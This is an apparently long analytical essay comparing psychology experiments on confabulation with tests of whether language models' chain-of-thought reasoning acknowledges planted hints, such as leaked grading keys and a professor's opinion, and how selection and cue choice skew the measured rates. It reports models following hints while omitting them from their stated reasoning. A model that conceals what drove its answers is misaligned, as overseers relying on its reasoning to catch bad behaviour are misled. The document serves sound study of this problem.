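The experts weren't asked to explain their low prediction, so we can't tell whether decades of tasks like the stockings led to it. They also had other grounds for pessimism, such as a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, cited by Newell and Shanks, in which the weights the stockbrokers reported and the weights implied by their stock selections had a correlation of only 0.34. However, the older studies may have underestimated how accurately people report their weights. Many relied on the assumption that everyone used the standard weighted sum, which fitted only 40% of Morris and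 colleagues' participants.

The new task may err in the other direction, by making people look more self-aware than they usually are. It listed every attribute by name, and all of them were respectable reasons for choosing a home or a film. The instructions told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. In the homes studies, about half the participants relied on a single attribute, which is easy to remember and report. Leaving these people out lowers the correlations only slightly, as the table shows, but Morris and colleagues accept that the set-up may have favoured awareness. People choosing a real home don't get a table of nine scores, and they may find it harder to notice unlabelled influences on their choice. Neither the correlation of 0.80 on this task nor what people failed to mention in the stockings study is a general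 measure of human self-knowledge.

### Whether tasks have to be engineered

One reasonable defence of artificial tasks is that without a planted cause, an experimenter usually has nothing to check an explanation against. Antony concedes that a fair test of introspection would be hard to design, because the person would need to have a reason and the experimenter would need to know what it was. She says it is much easier to arrange things so that the person has to be wrong.

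This justifies controlling the cause, but not choosing causes because people are likely to miss them. An experimenter can know the cause even when it is one that people would readily report. Nisbett and Bellows controlled the applicant's academic record as tightly as they controlled whether the reader expected to meet her. Morris and colleagues varied all nine attributes without looking for ones that would escape notice.

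The defence does hold for discovering unsuspected influences. Morris and colleagues' model can assign weights only to the nine attributes in the table. If something else had swayed people, such as the order of the rows, the model would not have identified it as a cause. (The researchers shuffled the rows to stop their order from distorting the results.) Researchers can discover that where an item sits on a table can affect what people buy only if they test position.

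To estimate how often people misreport their reasons, researchers would need to sample situations as well as people. The psychologist Egon Brunswik called this approach *representative design*. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (1956), he described it as a formidable practical task that would ideally need larger research projects than experimental psychology had ever seen.

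Experimenters often separate factors that normally go together so that they can measure the effect of each, but this can make people look less self-aware. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who uses excess weight and high blood pressure interchangeably when judging patients, because the two usually occur together. If an experimenter invents patients who have only one of them, the doctor may keep switching between the two. The analysis will then show that the doctor relied moderately on each, while the doctor rates both as very important and so seems to lack insight. In a 1992 study they cite, the importance people said they gave each factor matched their judgements better when the cases kept the natural links between factors.

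The engineered tasks do establish that confabulation occurs in healthy people. One good case, even a contrived one, is enough to refute the idea that people always know why they did something. The people who credited Maier's useless cue are such a case.

The frequency of confabulation is a different quantity. Let h be the share of everyday choices whose main cause is one that people would not think to mention. Then

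overall error rate = h × (error rate for those choices) + (1 − h) × (error rate for all other choices)

None of these experiments measures h, the share of cases in which the cause is one people would not think of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misreport such causes 90% of the time and other causes 10% of the time. If h is 5%, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%. If h is 50%, it is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 50%. A psychologist who tested only causes that people would not think of would report 90% in both cases.

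## Checking how the model tasks were chosen

The psychologists in the previous section looked for influences that people would overlook. Researchers who test language models also have to find hints that change some of the model's answers, because otherwise a hint test produces no percentage. Their choice of hints largely determines the rate.

### The first biasing cues

The hint test is based on a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and three colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems on which earlier language models had done worse than the average person. One of their two cues was a remark in which the user suggested an answer. For the other, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always A, then checked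 whether the model would keep picking A.

The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

These cues suited the purpose because the experimenters knew exactly what they had added to the prompt. But a run of As and a stranger's hunch are both poor reasons for an answer to a logic problem, so an explanation that gives only respectable reasons will leave them out, just as few shoppers would mention a garment's place on the table as a reason for buying it. The result of one in 426 comes from two early models and two cues of this kind, and it would be rash to expect the same from other cues.

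### How the choice of cue sets the rate

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) widened the range, testing nine forms of bias on seven question-answering tasks. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested reasoning models with cues from that work, using questions from MMLU.

The researchers explain that models switch answers about 1% to 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to any cue, so they wanted cues that caused more switching than that. The cues they chose mostly changed 10% to 30% of answers. They also replaced the user's opinion with a Stanford professor's because they had found that the user's opinion had less effect on current models.

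The table gives the share of switched answers in which each model's reasoning described the influence of the cue.

| Cue | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% |
| A black square beside one option | 25% | 35% | 17% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% | 0% | 10% |
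| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

A researcher who tested R1 only with the professor would conclude that it usually acknowledges what influenced it, while one who used only the last two rows would conclude that it almost never does.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. When the cue was the professor's opinion, R1's acknowledgment rate was 59%, compared with 7% for V3, a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Reasoning models mostly had higher rates on the other cues too. A hint test can therefore help show which of two models acknowledges a given cue more often, even when we can't infer much from either percentage about the models' explanations in general.

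*Lie to Me* found the same dependence in a larger set of models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, they ranged from 35.5% for the claim about an earlier conversation to 79.4% for unauthorised access, with the professor's opinion at 53.9% and the grader hint at 77.7%.

Individual models varied even more. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the professor in 24.2% of the answers the professor influenced, but acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, had the second-highest overall rate at 84.9%, but its rate was only 16.7% for the claim about an earlier conversation.

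Young had expected models to mention the subtler hints, such as metadata, least often. Instead, they mentioned hints that apply social pressure least often and hints that involve breaking rules most often, perhaps because training encourages models to flag ethical violations. As with Nisbett and Wilson, a partly mistaken prediction is evidence against rigging, but it doesn't make the six hints a fair sample of the things that influence a model's answers. The published average would have been lower with three more kinds of flattery and higher with three more kinds of stolen answer key.

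### Two figures for DeepSeek R1

Against Anthropic's 39% for R1, *Lie to Me* reports 74.8%, using the same categories of hint and the same benchmarks.

Young offers three likely reasons. The first is that the hints were worded differently. Anthropic's grader hint was Python code from which the model had to work out the expected answer, whereas Young's gave the contents of the grading key in plain English. In the hint about unauthorised access, Anthropic left the model to decide whether to use the information, while Young told it to. More explicit hints are probably easier to notice and mention. The second is that the R1 available through Young's provider may have changed since Anthropic's test. The third is that the two automatic scorers may have applied different criteria.

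The two averages also cover different hints. Anthropic's includes all six types, while Young's leaves out the visual pattern. R1 acknowledged that kind of cue only 25% of the time in Chua and Evans' test. If Young's average also counts every influenced answer equally, as Young's rate for all 12 models does, it is probably weighted towards the grader and unauthorised-access hints, which accounted for 59% of the influenced answers across those models.

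Other researchers reran Anthropic's test in 2026 with the original wording of the hints. Their figure for R1 was close to Young's and much higher than Anthropic's, so the wording can't fully explain the difference. Copies of R1 from two hosting companies behaved alike, which makes a faulty copy less likely. When the researchers used an older scoring model, the rate fell close to Anthropic's, so scoring seems to explain a large part of the difference. They had no explanation for why R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported.

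### Questions with no planted cue

All these cues are artificial, and models might explain themselves better when nobody is trying to sway them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for false explanations without planting cues. They asked a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" Yes can be the right answer to only one of these questions, so if the model reasons its way to Yes both times, at least one of its arguments is wrong. The researchers suspected that models tend towards Yes or No on certain kinds of question and then argue for that answer without mentioning the tendency.

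In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered Yes in all 25 responses to one version of the question and in 23 of 25 responses to the reverse. Its responses supported these contradictory answers by giving different release dates for one of the films, *Puratchikkaaran*. The researchers found that the model lacked information about when the film came out.

That case is fairly typical of what the questions were designed to do. According to the appendix to the 2026 version, the researchers built the set as follows:

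1. They took 29 kinds of fact from an existing dataset, such as the lengths of books, the latitudes of towns and the dates on which people died.
2. They had ChatGPT-4o rate how well known each item was from 1 to 10, and kept only those rated 5 or lower, to make the questions harder.
3. They removed names that could refer to more than one thing, and items whose true value they couldn't find in at least two sources.
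4. They paired items whose values differed by between 5% and 25% of the full range, with extra minimum gaps for some properties, such as two years for release dates.
5. They had a model discard ambiguous questions, and pairs in which answering Yes to both would not be a contradiction.

The third and fifth steps make the scoring more trustworthy. The second step and the upper limit in the fourth make it likely that the model lacks the information to answer, yet the prompt states that the question has "a clear YES or NO answer". Louise Antony's complaint about the stockings applies here, since a model that has to choose which of two unfamiliar films came out later has no good reason to give for its choice. Although the questions are worded naturally, their difficulty is not typical of what people ask chatbots.

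The criteria for calling a pair unfaithful work in the opposite direction and keep the rate down. Let y₁ be the share of Yes answers to the question whose correct answer is Yes, and y₂ the share of Yes answers to its reverse. The model's accuracy is then y₁ on the first question and 1 − y₂ on the second. Arcuschin and colleagues require three things:

- The two accuracies differ by at least half, so |y₁ + y₂ − 1| ≥ 0.5. With ten responses to each question, at least 15 of the 20 have to be the same. The film example scores 1 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.92.
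- Across all questions of that kind, such as those asking which book is shorter, the model's answers depart from an even split by at least 5%.
- The question that the model gets wrong more often is the one on which this general lean favours the wrong answer.

A model that said Yes in 14 of 20 responses would contradict itself fairly often without adding to the count.

Without a planted cause, however, the researchers have to infer the cause from the pattern of answers. They acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts might then honestly lead to the answer. Two findings count against this as a full explanation. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model kept its facts the same and changed its line of argument instead. And in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, a simple statistical predictor based on the model's internal activity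 before the reasoning began accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly answers to different kinds of question leaned towards Yes. The lean therefore exists before the reasoning, at least in that model. It is harder to say whether the lean produced any particular answer, and in about half of unfaithful pairs only the facts changed.

### From 30.6% to 1.84%

The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 30.6% of pairs unfaithfully. A later version gave 16.3%, and the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 1.84%. When the model can first think briefly, for up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), the rate in the latest version is 0.04%, or about two of 4,834 pairs.

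The model stayed the same throughout, so the fall has to come from the questions and the method. Other models' rates fell too:

| Model | Earlier version | ICML 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 16.3% | 1.84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 2.09% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.3% | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 4.9% | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking budget | 3.2% | 0.04% |

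The earlier set had 7,400 pairs drawn from 37 kinds of fact, and the items in each pair were neighbours in a sorted list. Arcuschin and colleagues said at the time that many of the pairs they counted as unfaithful were ambiguous. A city's area, for example, can mean the city proper or the wider urban area, so a model that used the narrow figure in one answer and the wide figure in the other could perhaps defend both. The researchers still counted such pairs because they thought a model that almost always switched definitions in the direction that preserved its answer was not reasoning even-handedly. Their suspicion is reasonable, but these pairs are weaker evidence than an invented release date.

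The researchers later refined their ambiguity filter through five rounds of checking by hand, and they credit this with bringing the rates down from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. But the 13.5% is for GPT-4o-mini, which the earlier version did not include. Among models in both versions, the highest rate is now Gemini 1.5 Pro's 6.54%, so the fall was steeper than the ranges suggest. ChatGPT-4o went from 7.0% to 0.49%, but the researchers used its February 2025 release the first time and its May release the second. The filter may not explain the whole fall, because the later set also covers fewer kinds of fact and no longer pairs items simply because they are neighbours.

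One of the researchers labelled a sample of the surviving pairs and judged 2.0% of them ambiguous, with a margin of error from 0.9% to 4.3%. That is about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate and several times DeepSeek R1's. A model won't always give the same answer to both questions in an ambiguous pair, so the remaining ambiguity need not explain these rates, but it could explain much of them. GPT-4o-mini's rate is harder to attribute to ambiguity, because the model was still unfaithful on 9.06% of pairs in a separate set of latitude and longitude questions designed to leave less room for interpretation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate on that set was 0.87%.

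The researchers also checked whether the unfaithful pairs had arisen by chance. For the eight models with low rates, they collected 100 responses to each question in the flagged pairs. On average, 76% of the pairs met the criteria again. For two of the models, all the pairs did, but those models had only about two and seven pairs, and the average for the other six was 69%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, it was 70%. Most of the contradictions are therefore stable, though a fair number of pairs met the criteria the first time partly by chance.

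Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% unfaithful rate with the short thinking budget seems to owe a lot to the model's saying that it didn't know, which is good but is not the same as explaining an answer accurately. With that budget, it declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it declined at least once on only 6.5%, and its unfaithful rate was 0.25%. About 80% of the pairs it answered unfaithfully at the larger budget included a question that the short-budget version had declined at least once. When the researchers gave all five models they tested the option of answering "N/A", the rate fell for four of them, including ChatGPT-4o, which went from 0.49% to 0.06%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly, to 2.01%.

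The published rates for the same model on the same general kind of question are therefore 30.6%, 16.3% and 1.84%. Someone comparing models with people could have chosen any of these. The 1.84% rate is the best measurement because its questions include the fewest ambiguous ones, but it is still a rate for obscure comparisons. The researchers list testing on real users' queries as future work.

### Whether models still follow hints

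One problem with planted cues is that models can stop responding to them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) for Claude 4 that Claude Opus 4 used the cues much less often than earlier models, and in some settings "essentially not at all". In September, the company said in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful, because the older tests depended on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw. In October, it described such tests as unworkable on recent models in the Claude Haiku 4.5 card.

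The results of the 2026 rerun contradict this. It covered ten Claude models and twenty others, and all of them still changed some answers to match wrong hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than those in Anthropic's original study, so both sides agree that the rate has fallen but disagree about whether enough hint-following remains to measure. The rerun has better evidence on that question because it gives rates for each model. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, followed wrong hints more often than any other Claude model in the rerun. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of all and rarely mentioned following the hints. For models this recent, however, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, which could omit a mention of the hint that was in the full text. Both companies have since released newer models.

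The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 help explain the disagreement. A user's stated opinion hardly changed its answers any more, so someone who tried only that hint would have concluded that the test no longer worked. But leaked grading code changed its answers more than any other wrong hint did, and a visual mark beside an option changed them 24% of the time.

The rerun also found that all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. Young's hints always pointed to wrong answers, and that choice could also have raised the rates in *Lie to Me*.

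When a cue stops working, researchers have to find another to keep testing, as Chua and Evans did when they changed the user in the cue to a professor. This is sensible, but it can hide an improvement. Suppose researchers add each of two cues to 1,000 questions. With an older model, each cue changes 200 answers, and the reasoning omits the cue in 150 of them. With a newer model, the first cue changes only 20 answers, and the reasoning omits it in 15 of them, while the results for the second cue stay the same.

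| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional omission rate, second cue only | 150 / 200 = 75% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Conditional omission rate, both cues | 300 / 400 = 75% | 165 / 220 = 75% |
| Overall omission rate, both cues | 300 / 2,000 = 15% | 165 / 2,000 = 8.25% |

A researcher who drops the first cue because it no longer changes enough answers will report a conditional rate of 75% for both models. Keeping the cue would not change that rate. The newer model gives nearly half as many answers influenced by a cue it doesn't mention, but only the overall rate shows this, and only if the researcher keeps testing the first cue.

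Replacing cues doesn't necessarily raise the conditional rate. In Young's data, models most often acknowledged the hints that changed the most answers, so selecting hints for strength alone would have lowered the omission rate. The conditional rate rises if models tend not to mention the cues that still change their answers, which may be true of GPT-5.6 but isn't true in general.

### What a stress test can establish

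Researchers who choose hard cases can reasonably defend the choice as a stress test. AI developers would like to read a model's chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, and some of that behaviour could come from a model under pressure to hide something. It therefore makes sense to look for conditions in which the written reasoning fails, even if those conditions are rare.

As in the human experiments, a few clear failures can refute a strong claim. Arcuschin and colleagues call their cases real but rare, and conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. That conclusion follows even from a rate of 1.84%. They add that a low rate can matter when a system generates thousands of candidate answers and picks the one that looks best, because the most polished argument may be misleading.

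The defence justifies the choice of tasks, but not every use of the resulting percentage. Chua and Evans say that their artificial tasks may not reflect realistic use, so their 59% can't be taken as the rate at which R1 acknowledges its influences in ordinary use. The figure also can't be compared directly with a human one, even though both come from stress tests. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would fail to recognise, while the hint researchers looked for influences that would change a model's answer, and nobody has measured the difficulty of the two tests on a common scale.

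## Checking which trials and participants were kept

Researchers often decide which trials and participants to count after looking at the results. In hint tests, they keep the trials in which the answer changed after a hint was added. In many psychology experiments, they keep the people who seem not to have noticed what was influencing them. Both rules can make models or people look less able to report their influences than they are.

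### People who seem unaware

Someone who hasn't noticed an influence can't mention it when explaining a choice. Psychologists have therefore looked for influences that affect people who show no awareness of them. The usual experiment measures each person's performance, such as how much faster they respond after a hidden stimulus, and their awareness, such as how well they can identify that stimulus when asked. The group often scores above chance on awareness, so researchers drop the people who scored well on it and analyse the rest.

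Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, calls this *post hoc data selection*. He simulated 200 people with two equations:

performance = 100·S + 30·e₁

awareness = 0.30·S + e₂

S is how much a person has picked up about the stimulus, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The two e terms are independent random errors, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because both scores depend on the same S, the simulation contains no unconscious knowledge. People who have picked up nothing average zero on both measures.

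Mean performance was 101, and the two scores correlated at 0.28. Shanks then kept only people with awareness scores of zero or below. Their performance still averaged 64 (95% confidence interval 43 to 85). A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the stimulus had affected people who were unaware of it.

The people who scored zero or below on the awareness test did so mostly because of measurement error. A low score can come from a small S or a large negative error, and in this simulation the errors are much larger than the differences in what people know. Choosing people for their low scores therefore selects for negative errors, which don't cancel out as they would across the whole sample. According to the equations, this group should average about −0.73 on the test, but their true awareness (0.30·S) should average about 0.21, compared with 0.30 for everyone.

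This is *regression to the mean*: people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. If z is the number of standard deviations a score lies from the average, Y is awareness, X is performance and r is their correlation, then the expected value is

z(X) = r·z(Y)

The quarter of simulated people with the lowest awareness scores averaged 1.3 standard deviations below the mean on awareness. The formula predicts that their performance would average 0.28 × −1.3 = −0.36 standard deviations from the mean, and the simulation gave −0.34. A standard deviation of performance is about 104 points, so the formula predicts a mean of about 101 − 0.36 × 104 = 64 points for them. If awareness scores were random, r would be zero and the "unaware" people would perform as well as everyone else.

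Shanks also found the effect in real data. In an experiment with 40 people, 14 scored at or below chance on the first half of an awareness test. If they had really been unaware, they should have done no better on the second half. Nine improved, two got worse and three stayed the same, with an average gain of 8 percentage points.

Researchers apply the same rule to single trials when they keep only those on which a person reports seeing nothing. In another of Shanks's simulations, people see half the stimuli, and only those stimuli affect their response times, by 100 milliseconds on average. Because their reports are fairly noisy, people call about 31% of the seen stimuli "unseen" and the same share of the unseen ones "seen". The trials reported as unseen then show an average effect of about 31 milliseconds, even though no unseen stimulus had any effect.

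### The dispute over selection

Much of the argument concerns a 2012 experiment that seemed to show unconscious arithmetic. The researchers presented a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one eye while flashing patterns at the other to hide it. People then read a number aloud, slightly faster when it was the answer. On a separate test, 34 of the 42 participants did better than chance at saying whether the sum's first digit was odd or even. The researchers excluded 25 people they judged to be aware of the sum and found an effect of about 15 milliseconds in the other 17.

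Shanks applied his formula to those 17 people, and it predicted a performance score of −0.155 standard deviations. The observed score was 0.181, with a confidence interval from −0.163 to 0.525, which just includes the prediction. Regression to the mean could therefore explain the result, but 17 people are too few to show that it does.

Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, replied that Shanks had overestimated the problem. They argued that selection inflates unconscious performance only if awareness improves performance. They considered selection no major concern when the awareness test is reliable and its scores don't correlate with performance.

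Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, answered that selection doesn't distort measured performance at all. It distorts measured awareness, by an amount that depends on the test's reliability, meaning how closely its scores agree when people take it again:

true awareness of those kept = group mean − reliability × (group mean − measured mean of those kept)

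Suppose a whole group averages 60% on a test where guessing gives 50%, and the people kept as "unaware" average 45%. If the test's reliability is 0.9, their true average is 60 − 0.9 × 15 = 46.5%. If it is 0.5, their true average is 52.5%, which is above chance, so these people are slightly aware on average.

Rothkirch and colleagues are right about where the error lies, but their opponents are partly right too. If aware and unaware people perform alike, misclassifying some aware people as unaware won't change the unaware group's average performance. But it is hard to know whether they perform alike, because a noisy awareness test also produces a low correlation between awareness and performance.

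Both sides agree that selection does little harm when the test is very reliable. The awareness tests in the arithmetic research had reliabilities of about 0.7 to 0.9, which seems unusually high. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* reports reliabilities of about 0.5 and 0.3 for large datasets from a common visual search task, and 0.15 for a study of memory suppression.

The cut-off for counting people as unaware also affects the result. Shanks's simulation of the arithmetic experiment produced an effect of 10.9 milliseconds in "unaware" people, but it counted anyone who scored up to 60% as unaware, as the original researchers had. When Rothkirch and colleagues counted only people below 50%, the simulated effect fell to about 2.5 milliseconds, so most of it had come from the lenient cut-off.

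Another proposed remedy is to require positive evidence that each person is unaware. A *Bayes factor* compares how well the "no awareness" and "some awareness" hypotheses predict a person's answers, so researchers can set aside people whose answers don't clearly favour either. *Progressing, not regressing* (Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues, 2023) found that one such method rarely produced false positives but left very little to analyse. In 15 of 19 real datasets, it classified at most one person as unaware. In simulations where everyone was unaware and a real effect existed, it detected the effect less than 20% of the time, even with 200 awareness trials per person.

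One proposed method estimates how large an effect misclassified people alone could produce, and counts only effects larger than that. It detected the simulated effect about 70% of the time under the same conditions. In the real data, it supported two of five effects that researchers had originally reported as significant. Unconscious influences may therefore be real in some of these experiments, but results from selected groups are weak evidence for them.

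Shanks's simplest recommendation is to measure awareness twice, for instance on the odd and even trials of one test. Researchers can then use one score to choose the unaware group and the other to check that it is unaware. But Yaron and colleagues calculate that it takes 213 trials to have a 90% chance of detecting awareness in someone whose true accuracy is 60%. Most interviews about why people made a choice ask far fewer questions.

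### Answers that moved by chance

Hint tests have a similar problem. Chua and Evans found that a model sometimes switches answers for reasons unrelated to any cue. If the new answer happens to be the hinted option, researchers will count it as influenced by the hint. The model is right not to mention the hint, since it had no effect, but the test scores this as an omission.

Let p be the share of all questions on which the hint truly moves the answer, and q the share on which the answer moves to the hinted option by chance. Let m be the rate at which the model mentions the hint when it truly moved the answer. If the model never mentions the hint after a chance move, then:

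1. The moved answers are a share p + q of all questions.
2. The moved answers that mention the hint are a share m·p.
3. The observed mention rate is therefore m·p / (p + q).

With p = 0.15, q = 0.05 and m = 0.60, a test of 1,000 questions has 150 true moves and 50 chance moves. The model mentions the hint in 90 of the true moves, which is 45% of all 200 moves. It therefore appears to leave out the hint's influence 55% of the time, but the actual rate is 40% of the true moves.

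The error grows as hints lose their effect:

| Answers truly moved (p) | Answers moved by chance (q) | True mention rate (m) | Observed mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 60% | 53% |
| 15% | 5% | 60% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 60% | 30% |

A newer model that resists hints can therefore look less faithful than its predecessor, even if it reports real influences just as often.

To estimate q, researchers can choose in advance the option the hint would have pointed to, run the unhinted questions a second time, and count how often the answer moves to that option. If it moves on 5% of questions without the hint and 20% with it, about 15% are true moves. Multiplying the observed 45% by 0.20/0.15 gives the true 60%. A neutral remark in place of the hint would be an even better control, since any change in wording can disturb an answer.

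Anthropic's test did correct for chance. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the formula they took from it:

corrected rate = the smaller of (observed mention rate / α) and 1

The factor α, which is between 0 and 1, corrects for answers that changed by chance. If α is the share of changed answers that changed because of the hint, it equals 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 in the example, and the corrected rate is again 0.45/0.75 = 60%. The rate is capped at 1 because a poor estimate of α could otherwise push it above 100%. On this account, chance changes are not a good reason to dismiss the low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, although the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of α.

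*Lie to Me* made no such correction. Young ran each unhinted question once per model and counted every later switch to the hinted option as influence. He set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This reduces chance switches but may not eliminate them. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, mention that a model service sometimes returned different responses at that setting.

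Even a small q could affect Young's comparisons. MiniMax-M2.5 moved to the hinted option on 20.2% of runs and mentioned the hint in 73.1% of the moved answers it was scored on. Qwen3.5-27B moved on 44.6% and mentioned it in 68.3%. If 2% of each model's runs had moved by chance, the corrected mention rates would be roughly 81% and 72%, doubling the gap between them. (The 2% is invented, and the movement figures again include the rearranged options.)

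Dividing by α can also overcorrect, because a model might mention a hint that had no effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may bring up the hint only at the end, when checking its answer. If the model mentioned the hint after 60% of chance moves and 60% of moves the hint caused, the observed rate would already be correct at 60%, and the correction would wrongly raise it to 80%.

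Another solution is to make chance matches very unlikely. *CRoS* (2026) includes a question about the probability of getting exactly two heads in six coin flips. The correct answer is 0.234375, but the hint gives 0.24609375. A model might get the question wrong without the hint, but it would hardly ever arrive at that number by chance.

### Questions on which the respondent was unsure

Chance moves are most common on questions where the model has no settled answer, and they never occur on questions it always answers the same way. Suppose that over many runs a model chooses C 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. If we pair an unhinted run with a hinted one, the answer moves to C in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs. If we pair two unhinted runs, it moves to C in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs. Chance therefore accounts for half of the apparent influence on this question.

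Researchers can only find this out by repeating the question. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) therefore separates the established fact that one sampled answer differed when the hint was present from the stronger interpretation that the model chose its answer first and then wrote reasoning to fit. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples the model at different points in its reasoning to see how sentences encouraged by the hint change the distribution of final answers.

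A second problem remains after removing the answers that changed by chance, because hints also tend to have more influence when the respondent is unsure. A professor's remark can tip a close decision more easily than it can overturn a firm one. The answers that a hint test keeps therefore come disproportionately from uncertain questions, where the model may explain itself differently.

In the following invented example, two respondents each answer 1,000 questions and differ only in how many they are unsure about. For both, a hint changes 5% of the answers they are sure of, and they mention the hint in 90% of those cases. It changes 50% of the answers they are unsure of, and they mention it in 30% of those cases.

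| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sure questions | 800 | 400 |
| Moved, and mentioning the hint | 40, of which 36 | 20, of which 18 |
| Unsure questions | 200 | 600 |
| Moved, and mentioning the hint | 100, of which 30 | 300, of which 90 |
| Observed mention rate | 66/140 = 47% | 108/320 = 34% |

B looks considerably less faithful only because of which questions the test kept. The example assumes that respondents mention hints less often when they are unsure. The opposite is also plausible, since someone with no idea of the answer may readily say that they chose the professor's. The selection would then make B look more faithful.

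This is a serious problem for comparing people with models, because they are unsure about different things. DeepSeek R1, for example, answered 81.5% of the GPQA science questions correctly in Young's runs without hints. A hint would probably sway most laypeople on most of those questions, but it would sway the model mainly on the few it found difficult, so the retained trials would not be comparable even if both were given the same questions.

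Pan and Pan measured a related selection effect. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed an intermediate value, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. They then compared the success rate on all problems with the rate on only those the model had answered correctly before the change. For the model GLM-5.3, the rates were 50.7% and 58.1%. The gap always equals

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

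where A is 1 if the answer changed correctly, C is 1 if the original answer was right, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. GLM-5.3 got 51.5% of the original problems right, and the covariance was about 0.038, so the gap was 0.038/0.515, or 7.4 percentage points. The problems kept had fewer steps on average, which accounted for about 43% of the gap. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smaller ones could easily be chance.

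Their remedy is to score every problem. Researchers can't fully apply this to hint tests, because a model can't truthfully report an influence that didn't occur. They could instead measure how settled the model's answer to each question was before adding the hint, and report mention rates separately for questions with settled and unsettled answers. Selection is harmless if whether researchers keep a trial is unrelated to the outcome they score, because the gap in the formula is then zero.

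Some studies select more than once. Luo and colleagues began with 2,000 hinted questions, but for their other measures of faithfulness they used only subsets of 100 and 86 on which the hint had flipped the two models' answers. They chose these subsets because they expected more omissions there, which is reasonable for testing a remedy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* keeps only the flipped answers that don't mention the hint, so its 185 cases from one model can't be used to estimate how often that model leaves hints out.

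### Swap studies after someone notices

In swap experiments, the main question is what to do once a participant has caught the trick. In the earlier experiment with 22 people, Johansson's team calculated the detection rate both with and without the trials after each person's first detection. The two percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Swaps | Detections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 110 | 35 | 32% |
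| Up to and including each person's first detection | about 65 | 13 | 20% |
| Later trials, discarded | about 45 | 22 | about 49% |

People become more watchful after catching a swap, so 32% is probably too high an estimate for unsuspecting people. But 20% may be too low, because the rule also removes the most observant people early, while everyone else continues to contribute trials.

Suppose 40 of 80 people notice any given swap half the time, the other 40 never do, and nobody becomes more suspicious. The true detection rate is 25% on every swap. With three swaps and the discarding rule, the experimenter counts 20 detections in 80 swaps, then 10 in 60, then 5 in 50. That makes 35 out of 190, or 18%, so the rule lowers the measured rate by 7 points even though there was no increase in suspicion to correct for.

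Counting only the first swap each person faces avoids both problems, because before that swap nobody has caught one or been dropped from the count. This leaves only one trial per person, so researchers need more participants to measure the rate precisely.

Dropping suspicious participants altogether would be far worse. In the experiment with 22 people, this would leave only the nine who missed every swap, so the miss rate would rise from 68% to 100%. In the later face study, Johansson and colleagues kept the participants who noticed a swap, apart from the two who saw a bungled trick.

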